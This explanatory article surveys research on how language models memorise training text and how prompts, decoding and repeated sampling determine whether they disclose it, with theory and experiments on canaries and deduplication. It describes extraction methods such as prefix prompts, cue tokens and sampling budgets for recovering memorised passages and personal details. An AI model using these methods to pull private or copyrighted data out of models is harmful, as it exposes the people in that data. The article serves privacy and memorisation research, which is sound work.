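# How language models disclose memorised training data under unexpected prompts

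## What it means for a model to memorise and disclose text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, trained on a very large collection of documents, including web pages, books and computer code. Most of what it learns from them is general, such as grammar, facts, style and the usual structure of a recipe or news report. But it can also reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. This raises privacy questions, since training data can contain people's names and phone numbers, and copyright questions, since it also contains books, news articles and song lyrics. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI.

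A model may store a memorised passage for years without outputting it. Whether the passage appears depends on what people type and on how the software turns the model's probabilities into text.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

Models read and write tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and a long word breaks into several tokens, as Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains. OpenAI estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

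These probabilities come from the model's weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a document in the weights as they would in a database. Lemley and Cooper point out that even a model's builders typically do not know which information it retains, or where. Researchers therefore study memorisation mostly through the text a model produces and the probabilities it assigns.

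The decoding method is the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small hardware effects. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies from run to run. A common variant, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens. The variation comes from the random draw, as the model's weights stay the same. Many commercial products use sampling, while much of the early research on memorisation used greedy decoding.

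A base model has only learned to continue text. Given the opening of a news article, it writes more of the article. Most people use an aligned model, which is a base model trained further to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The distinction between base and aligned models is not always clear. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which researchers often treat as a base model, had some further training before its release, though not enough to make it a chatbot.

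Alignment changes what a model outputs. Cooper (2026) notes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that standard extraction methods tend not to get training data out of aligned chatbots, but that fine-tuning such a model on new data can make it output the older text. A product like ChatGPT also includes software that may filter prompts or outputs, so the user may never see a passage that the model would produce on its own.

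### The probability of a whole passage

The probability that a model produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the prompt and all the tokens before it. For a passage of ℓ tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token ℓ | prompt, tokens 1 to ℓ − 1)

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences per token become large differences over the whole passage. If each token of a 50-token passage has probability 0.98, the passage has probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and roughly one run in three will produce it. At 0.90 per token, the figure is about 0.005, or one run in two hundred. At 0.50, it is below one in 10¹⁵. In real passages, the probabilities vary more from token to token, and one improbable token is enough to make the whole passage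 improbable.

People can also try more than once. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the passage at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces a passage with probability p = 0.36 on each attempt, seven attempts give a better than 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At p = 0.005, reaching the same chance takes nearly 600. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a passage with probability 10⁻²¹. A 95% chance of seeing that passage at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Any claim that someone "can" extract a passage therefore assumes a query budget, the number of attempts that person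 could realistically make.

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that a handful of samples would find. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, trace one such case in Pythia 12B, an open research model. They gave it 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50. The true token was the model's most probable choice for the first 36 of those, but only its second choice for the 37th, so greedy decoding chose a different token there and did not return to the passage. If it had chosen the true token, every remaining one would have been its top choice. Top-k sampling with k = 40 took that second choice often enough to produce the complete passage 16.2% of the time, though a greedy test would have recorded the passage as not extractable.

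### Memorisation, extraction and disclosure

A model has memorised a training passage when its weights encode the passage, so that it gives the passage unusually high probability. Extraction occurs when the model reproduces a memorised passage in response to a prompt. Disclosure is any appearance of memorised training content in an output, whether or not someone was looking for it.

Papers define these terms in different ways. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, use "extraction" only when a user intends to get the text out, and "regurgitation" for reproduction regardless of intent, which is close to disclosure. They use "reconstruction" for recovering the text from the model by any means, not only ordinary generation. A survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, lists more than half a dozen definitions of memorisation.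 Most depend on whether an output matches the training text, but counterfactual memorisation measures how much the model's predictions would change if its developers had left the passage out of training.

People dispute whether reproduced text comes from the model or from the prompt. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 and showed GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could find the day's lead article in a toothpick, given a precise enough way of measuring it. If the prompt carries all the information, we learn nothing about the object from its output. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model differs from a toothpick because memorisation happens during training and makes some outputs far easier to produce than others.

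Whether a model's output is evidence of memorisation depends partly on how much of it the prompt already contained. Lemley and Cooper describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B received a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a measured similarity of 99.2%. The snippet was too short to have supplied that much text. But when a user pastes in a sentence and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot can copy it from the prompt, even if the sentence is also in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested this kind of repetition on an aligned version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, using 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both kinds at essentially the same rate, so success at the task was not evidence of memorisation.

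A long verbatim reproduction is strong evidence that a model memorised a text, provided that the prompt did not supply it, but a failed attempt shows only that one procedure did not retrieve the text. Lemley and Cooper tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which they know was in Llama's training data. Prompts of various lengths produced fluent prose in a similar style, including characters the prompt had not named, but no near-verbatim text. The model may never have memorised the wording, but it is also possible that the prompts were the wrong ones or that the decoding method missed the passage, as greedy decoding did in the Pythia case. An exact-match test also counts an output as a failure if it differs from the original by a comma.

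### The prefix test

Most measurements of memorisation use a design called discoverable extraction. Researchers split a passage from the training data in two, give the model the first part (the prefix), and check whether it continues with the second (the suffix). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a phone number. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", researchers prompt the model with "My phone number is" and count the sequence as extractable if the model continues with "555-6789".

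Their version used greedy decoding and gave a yes-or-no result. Hayes and colleagues instead calculate the suffix's generation probability, meaning the probability that the model produces exactly that continuation. They get this from a single pass over the passage, then use the attempts formula to calculate how many tries an extraction would take. To check the method, they generated 1,000 outputs for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated ones.

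By convention the suffix is at least 50 tokens long. Cooper puts this at roughly 37 words, while Carlini and colleagues give an average of 25 words for their own dataset, which mixed ordinary prose with material such as source code. By the product rule, an accidental match becomes rapidly less likely as the passage grows, because each further token is another point at which the text could have differed. Any competent model of English could produce a five-word run such as "two cups on the table", Cooper's example. Even 50 tokens can be predictable when the text is a number sequence or a stock phrase, so careful studies run the same test on similar text that the model never saw, as a comparison.

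The prefix test requires the exact opening of the passage, which auditors with access to the training data have but outsiders usually lack. Carlini and colleagues observe that a passage which can only be extracted with an exact 100-token prompt is probably safe from attack in practice. For the same reason, an auditor without the training data is likely to miss much of what a model has stored. The test also measures capability, meaning what a model can be made to reproduce, which may differ greatly from its propensity to reproduce text in everyday use.

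### Leaks that do not come from the weights

A chatbot can output someone else's text without having memorised it. Many systems use retrieval: before the model answers, other software fetches documents or web pages and places them in the prompt, and the model can copy from them. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents involving language models into five types, and the reproduction of training data is only one. The rest are:

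- exposure of stored chats, through a breach at the provider or terms that users did not understand
- leaks of chats or retrieved documents through AI agents that pass data to outsiders
- inference of personal details, such as age or location, from text that does not state them
- collection of scattered public facts about a person through automated search.

More than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became exposed through public links, but none of that text came from the model's weights. Secrets that a user types into the current conversation are also a separate matter, as *PrivDrift* (2026) notes, because they are in the model's prompt and need not be stored in its parameters. Mireshghallah and Li think researchers give memorisation too much attention relative to these other risks. The categories can overlap, because several providers train on users' chats unless the users opt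 out, and a model may later reproduce those chats from memory.

In practice, an investigator first has to rule out other ways the model could have obtained the text. In a German case over song lyrics, lawyers for the music-rights society GEMA switched off web search before they questioned ChatGPT, so that it could not look up the lyrics, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes the resulting test as checking whether the model, without an online search, repeatedly gives the same or nearly the same answer to simple prompts.

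### The same passage under different prompts

Early work on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, already showed that how much memorised text a model discloses depends on the prompt. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave the model three prompts containing the opening digits of π, using the same weights and greedy decoding each time. It produced 25 correct digits when given only the opening digits, 799 when the prompt also named the number, and 824 when another mathematical constant came first.

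The 273 passages that the team had found by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web text behaved in much the same way. The team could not reliably reproduce any of them from its original prompt, but GPT-2 produced nearly all of them with high probability when the prompt included all the text that had come before the memorised part.

Later studies found the same sensitivity under more controlled conditions. In a test set weighted towards long and often-repeated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of passages from a six-billion-parameter model with a 50-token prefix, and 65% with a 450-token prefix. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) kept the prefix and suffix fixed and changed only the document placed before them. This alone made some passages extractable and others not.

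These swings are large because the token probabilities multiply. A prompt that raises the average token probability from 0.90 to 0.98 makes a 50-token passage about seventy times more likely. If the average starts at 0.50, the same prompt takes the passage from practically impossible to something a user might see on the first or second try. This arithmetic does not explain why one prompt raises those probabilities and another, which may look just as relevant to a person, does not.

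## Theory: why rare text is stored and why the prompt decides whether it comes out

Language models learn mostly from patterns that recur across many documents, but they can also store a passage that appears in their training data only once or twice. Theoretical work since 2019 suggests that when data contains many rare cases, a model loses accuracy if it ignores single examples. This differs from the usual account in machine learning courses, which treats memorisation as the opposite of learning and holds that a good model extracts the general pattern and ignores the quirks of single examples.

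### The long-tail argument

The argument comes from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) and concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label to each input, such as "bird" to a photograph. Modern classifiers typically get 95% to 100% of their training labels right, even when they get only 50% to 80% right on new inputs. They can also learn labels that researchers assigned at random, with no pattern to find. They must therefore be memorising some labels, and Feldman asked whether this helps them.

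Feldman measures the memorisation of a label by comparing models trained with and without the example:

memorisation = P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it)

An ordinary photograph of a robin scores close to zero because the model can learn the label from the other robins in the data, while a very unusual photograph may score close to one.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, or subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, can be grouped by species, angle and whether the bird is in the sky or in foliage. A few groups are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution its long tail. Many of the rare groups will appear exactly once in a dataset.

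Some of these single examples are worth memorising. If a group makes up about 1/n of all data, the model has a reasonable chance of encountering another example from it, and having memorised the first will help the model label the next. Other single examples come from groups so rare that the model will almost never encounter them again, so memorising them doesn't help. One example isn't enough to determine how common its group is, so a learning method has to memorise both kinds to be sure of including the useful ones.

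Feldman turns this into a lower bound on error:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once. If α is a group's frequency, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over possible frequencies. The term α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that the group appears exactly once in n examples, and the extra α in the numerator is the chance that the next input comes from it.

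Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples. The group frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their group, and each of these that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, so it loses 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible method has an error of about 15% in this setting.

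The result depends on several assumptions. The learning method must not have access to the frequency of each group in advance, or it could skip the useless examples. The label of a rare group must not be predictable from the rest of the data. Learning one example must change the model's predictions for the rest of its group, which Feldman proves for some simple classifiers and considers likely for neural networks. Groups with a frequency near 1/n must also make up a substantial share of the data. Without them, ignoring examples that are the only one from their group barely increases the error, however many such examples there are. The comparison is with the best possible method, so a less accurate model may memorise much less.

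Some evidence for the argument already existed in 2019. Differential privacy is a training technique that limits how much any one example can affect the model, so it also limits memorisation. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, a network trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same network trained without it. Arpit and colleagues found that some training techniques made networks worse at learning random labels but hardly reduced their accuracy on real ones. This seemed to contradict the argument, but Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly, so they were still memorising.

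### The test on image classifiers

A direct test has to measure memorisation for every example, and retraining a model without each example in turn would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used thousands instead. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so every image was in some training sets and missing from others. For any image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with the rest.

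On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by about 2.6. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and labelling mistakes, as expected from the argument.

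If the argument is right, single training images should also help with particular new images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs covered 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these appeared in only one pair. When they removed the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss was on the matching test images, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

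Part of this effect comes from how the images were collected. The strongest pairs, with an effect above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and memorising one picture helps if the test contains a copy of it. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. The experiment is good evidence for the argument about image labels, though a label is much less to store than a paragraph.

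### Details that are useless for the task

A memorised passage can contain a phone number that doesn't help predict any other text. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) asked in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* whether accurate learning can require storing even such irrelevant details.

One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. There are many strings of d random bits, each with its own identifier. A training example gives the model an identifier and the start of its string, cut off at a random point. The test gives the identifier again with a start of a different length, and the model has to predict the next bit. It will need only one bit of the string, but it cannot know in advance which one, so it has to store nearly everything it saw. For a string that appears once, and without noise in the data, Brown and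 colleagues prove that the model must store at least

((d + 1)/2) × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of what it saw and ε is how far its error is above the minimum. The function h is the binary entropy, which is close to zero when ε is small. With ε = 0.01, the model has to store about 86% of those bits.

In their other task, most of the details the model stores are useless. The model has to sort examples into groups. Each group has fixed values for a few features, and the rest are random. When there is only one example from a group, the fixed features can't be distinguished from the random ones, so the model has to store a large share of both.

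These results hold for every learning method, so avoiding the problem would take more data rather than a better algorithm. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how the amount of memorisation required falls as the model sees more examples from the same group. In the sorting task, each further example cuts it about fourfold. In a similar task with continuous data, it falls much more slowly, and ten examples still require about a tenth as much memorisation as one. The extra examples have to be different members of the group, because exact copies give the model nothing new to compare and, in experiments, make storage more likely.

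Feldman and colleagues also explain why the argument should apply to language models. Predicting the next token is a form of classification, with one label for every token in the vocabulary. Models represent similar contexts in similar ways, so the contexts form groups, many of which are rare. This explanation is plausible but unproven for real text. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

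A model may have to store data that nobody can extract. The proofs concern how much information about the training data the model contains, and Brown and colleagues leave open whether an efficient attacker could recover it. In their tests on small classifiers with artificial data, simple attacks recovered on average over 97% of the bits of single examples. One attack chose a group and searched for the input that the classifier most confidently assigned to that group, so the attacker already knew what to ask for.

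### How much a model can store

A model has a fixed number of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, so it can store only a limited amount of data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

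Each of their sequences had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Identifying one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the sequence probability p, then log₂(1/p) bits are enough to write the sequence down with the model's help. The model has memorised the difference:

bits memorised = 704 − log₂(1/p)

In models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total number of memorised bits rose with the size of the training dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

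For a modern model, this leaves very little room per document. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. Suppose, for illustration, that storing ordinary text takes 3 bits per token beyond what the model has learned about language in general. The entire capacity would then hold about 10 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the data. The model also needs capacity for everything else it learns, so on these assumptions the true share would be smaller.

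The team repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. Models memorised individual sequences until their capacity was full. When trained on more data than that, they memorised less about each sequence and became better at predicting new text. On the largest datasets, they completed training sequences almost exactly as often as sequences they had never seen, so the successes came from their general ability to predict text. But this is an average over text without duplicates, and a model could still store a few unusual passages very well.

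The figure of 3.6 is not a constant of nature. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the main estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels on another family of models and found about 0.8. Training time matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each artificial fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times, according to Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*

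Basareh and colleagues think most such estimates are too low. They trained very small models for up to 40,000 passes over the data, with carefully tuned settings, and found that the number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token). But their largest dataset had only 49,920 facts, and they left the table of token representations, which grows with the dataset, out of their main parameter count. Large language models see most of their training text only a few times, so the lower estimates are probably closer to what they store in practice.

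The capacity limit also qualifies the long-tail argument. If top accuracy requires storing most rare examples, a model with room for only a fraction of a percent of its data can store some of them but can't reach top accuracy on rare cases.

### Why a stored passage needs the right cue

Training on a passage raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it in the document. It does not directly teach the model to produce the passage in other contexts. Similarly, in Brown and colleagues' string task, the model needs a string only after it has seen the matching identifier.

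A single token can greatly change the probability that a model outputs a memorised passage. Suppose a model has memorised a 50-token passage so well that, once the passage has started, each of the remaining 49 tokens has probability 0.99. The first token has probability 0.001 under an ordinary prompt and 0.5 under a prompt with the right cue, such as the sentence that came before the passage in the training data. A third prompt already includes the first token.

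| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the right cue | Prompt that includes the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.001 | 0.5 | already given |
| Probability of the other 49 tokens | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the whole continuation | 0.0006 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it | about 4,900 | 9 | 4 |

The weights are the same in all three cases. Someone who tried the ordinary prompt a hundred times would have a 6% chance of seeing the passage, and might well conclude that the model had not memorised it. Greedy decoding would almost certainly miss it. The prefix test avoids this problem by supplying the passage's opening words.

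The improbable token can also come later, as it did in the Pythia example. A second token with probability 0.001 would raise the number of attempts needed with the ordinary prompt to nearly 5 million. Real cases are more complicated, because a cue usually changes the probabilities of later tokens too.

Whether 0.0006 is a small probability depends on how many people use the model. One person who sends the ordinary prompt a few times probably won't see the passage, but if a million people each send it once, about 600 of them will.

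### Why nobody can test every prompt

A tester would have to check every possible prompt to show that a model will never disclose a passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Checking them at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but gibberish can also make a model disclose a passage, and the sensible prompts alone are far too many to check.

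Testers can search for effective prompts instead, but if a search fails, a better one might have succeeded. A successful search can also mislead, because several of the definitions that Xiong and colleagues list count a passage as memorised if any prompt makes the model produce it, and the model may only be copying from the prompt. Morris and colleagues add that a model can also work out an answer, such as the sum of two numbers, without having seen it before. Limiting the length of the prompt, or allowing only the true prefix, makes it harder to include the answer in the prompt, but does not separate memory from general ability.

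For everyday use, the relevant quantity is an average over the prompts that people actually send:

P(disclosure) = Σ P(prompt) × P(passage | prompt)

If one prompt in 10,000 contains the cue from the example, and the others almost never produce the passage, the passage will appear in about 31 of every million responses. Outside researchers rarely know which prompts people send to a commercial model, and the mix changes over time. The average is also a poor guide to deliberate extraction, since an attacker who finds the right cue can reuse it.

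### Which passages, and which cues

Theory gives reasons for a model to store some rare text, but it does not identify which text. Feldman's bound depends on how many single examples a model gets wrong, and the argument relies on useful examples being indistinguishable from useless ones. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call it an open problem to predict, without fully training a large model, which sequences it will memorise. Knowing how often and how recently the model saw a sequence is not enough to predict this. They cite evidence that models absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though models have more unused capacity before that. This may be because a model must first learn enough about language to store a passage word for word.

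There is even less theory about cues. In the string task, the cue is the identifier, which the researchers define in advance. Real documents have no such identifier, but a title, a neighbouring sentence or an unusual name might serve as a cue. None of these proofs shows which cue will work for a given passage, or whether a seemingly unrelated prompt will also work, so researchers have to test this.

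## Controlled training experiments: which sequences get stored

Tests on a finished model can show that it memorised a sentence, but they rarely show why. The sentence may have appeared hundreds of times in the training data, or it may be easy to predict. Researchers can separate these causes by controlling the training. They add a text to the data, choose how often and when it appears, and compare the resulting model with one trained without it.

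### Canaries and exposure

The method comes from work on text-completion systems, such as those that suggest the end of a sentence in an email. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a system could complete one user's sentence with another user's secret. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small network of about 600,000 parameters on the combined text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network completed the number.

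To measure how strongly a model stores such a secret, they planted canaries, artificial sequences with a fixed format and a random part. One format was "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, which allows a billion possible canaries. They planted one of these and, after training, ranked all the possibilities by the probability the model gave them. The exposure of the planted canary is

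exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

If the canary ranks first out of 10⁹ candidates, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), which is about 30, the maximum possible. At rank 1,000 it would be about 20. A canary that was not in the training data has a median exposure of 1. In one experiment, the planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

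High exposure does not mean that an ordinary user will see the secret. In the same experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary began with 2, so greedy decoding would have missed it. The team had to use a search algorithm that compared many possible continuations. For canaries with about a billion possibilities, this search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (They estimated exposure from a fitted curve, so the values can exceed the theoretical maximum.)

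*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the exposure measure to fine-tuning because it can detect a small rise in the probability of a planted code (a canary) even when the model never outputs the code. Exposure values are comparable only if the set of possible canaries is the same.

Whether a model stores a canary depends on more than the number of repetitions. Carlini and colleagues trained the same kind of network with two settings and got nearly identical accuracy but very different exposure. With one of the settings, nine copies were enough for extraction. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text in emails, even 10,000 copies among more than a billion training sequences gave an exposure of only 10, meaning the canary was about a thousand times more probable than a random alternative. That was still far too little for extraction.

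Training for too long did not explain the memorisation. Exposure rose while the network was getting better at predicting new text, and stopped rising when the network stopped improving. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for excessive training, did not reduce exposure.

### Planting passages in language models

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, planted ordinary web passages instead of random digits in Pythia, the family of open models that Hayes and colleagues also used. They took checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, and trained each one further on the original data twice, once with the planted passages and once without. The passages were 256 tokens long and newer than Pythia's training data.

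Huang and colleagues first tested whether a model can store a passage after seeing it once. They put a passage in the first batch, the group of sequences a model processes before each weight update, and then tested the model every ten updates. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a passage on average, and larger batches reduced this further. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. They conclude that models with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage word for word from one exposure.

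That seems to contradict reports of models reproducing text that appeared only once in their training data. Huang and colleagues checked a sample of passages Pythia had memorised and found that 94% occurred at least once per five million training examples. They read the remaining 6% and found other explanations. More than half of these passages were templates whose variable content was already in the prompt. Others were variants of more common text with different spacing or punctuation, or followed a pattern such as a number sequence. In some cases, the model could already produce the passage before training on it.

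The result covers only 16 passages and concerns word-for-word reproduction. A model can retain something from a single example without being able to reproduce it word for word, and Feldman's long-tail argument requires only that it retain something.

Huang and colleagues also found that better models store more. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of the planted passages than earlier ones did after the same number of repetitions. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced longer stretches after 20 repetitions than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. When the team shuffled the tokens of a passage, the models usually stored less of it, even though shuffled text is full of rare combinations that could serve as cues. Models seem to use what they have learned about ordinary language to store a passage.

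In a further test, while a model was reproducing a passage planted in its training data, the team replaced its internal representation of a prompt token with the one it computes for unrelated text. Some tokens of the passage changed, but others did not, because the model could predict them from the preceding words as it would in ordinary text. Only part of a memorised passage therefore depends on the cue in the prompt.

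### The Hubble models

Huang and colleagues added passages to models that others had already partly trained. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model has a standard version and a version with planted text, including book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts.

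The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset. This fits the Smart Compose result, and Wei and colleagues suggest that developers can dilute sensitive text by training on more data. But increasing model size made storage easier, as the 8-billion-parameter model stored texts with fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model needed.

The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages with four copies in its training data, but word-for-word reproduction showed no difference until there were 16 copies. A single copy was enough to raise accuracy on some of the planted test questions, so one exposure can affect a model even if the model can't recite the text.

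When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the same model supplied missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt included most of the biography, but with considerably lower accuracy if it gave only the person's name. Accuracy also varied between details. Models stored occupations, email addresses and identification codes differently from the rest, so one fact in a document may be retrievable while the one next to it is not.

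The direction of the question also affected whether a test revealed what the model had stored. Wei and colleagues added chats by users with invented personalities to the training data. When they gave the model a username and ten personality descriptions to choose from, it did little better than chance. When they gave it the description and asked for the username, it was right up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

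### Repeated text and its removal

Web data contains far more repetition than these experiments do. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that C4, a widely used collection of web pages, contains one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations 61,036 times.

Models output repeated training sequences disproportionately often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models generate text freely and counted how often training sequences appeared in it. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. Doubling the number of passes over the data made training sequences about three times as common in the output, however many copies they had.

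These counts don't prove that repetition is the cause, because the kinds of text that the web repeats, such as licences and advertisements, may also be easier to store. Retraining is a better test. Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions. For one version, they deleted any string of at least 50 tokens that had already occurred elsewhere. For the other, they removed whole documents that closely resembled another document. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt.

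After one pass over the data, 1.93% of the tokens generated by the original model were in copied passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing exact repeats from the training data reduced this to 0.14%, and removing similar documents reduced it to 0.19%. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original, and sometimes better. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts from each of two models, the original and the one trained without exact repeats, and counted distinct copied sequences of 400 characters. They found 1,427,212 from the original and 68,090 from the other, about a twentieth as many.

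Text that a model writes without a prompt mostly reveals its most common memorised sequences. Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents. When a document had near-duplicates in the data, the model trained on the original data closely reproduced the real continuation more than 40% of the time. Models trained on deduplicated data did this less often, but they still copied text that had duplicates in the original data more often than text that had none, evidently because some repetition had survived. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the same models with prefixes from the training data, point out that no method can find every duplicate in hundreds of gigabytes of text, partly because there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate.

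### Near-duplicates

Exact matching misses text that changes slightly from copy to copy. Lee and colleagues found travel advertisements in C4 that were identical except for the cities and dates, and news reports that appeared on several sites with different opening words. Experiments show that these variants matter because they reinforce one another, rather than each being learned separately.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted a 100-token sequence in each of 100 books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Each sequence appeared ten times in its book, either in identical copies or with some tokens replaced. To measure memorisation, they used the model's probabilities to distinguish planted sequences from similar ones absent from its training data. A score of 0.5 on this test is chance and 1 is perfect.

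| Copies in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, about a third of the tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a hundred can be enough to evade a filter that detects identical strings of 50 tokens. In this experiment, those replacements barely reduced memorisation.

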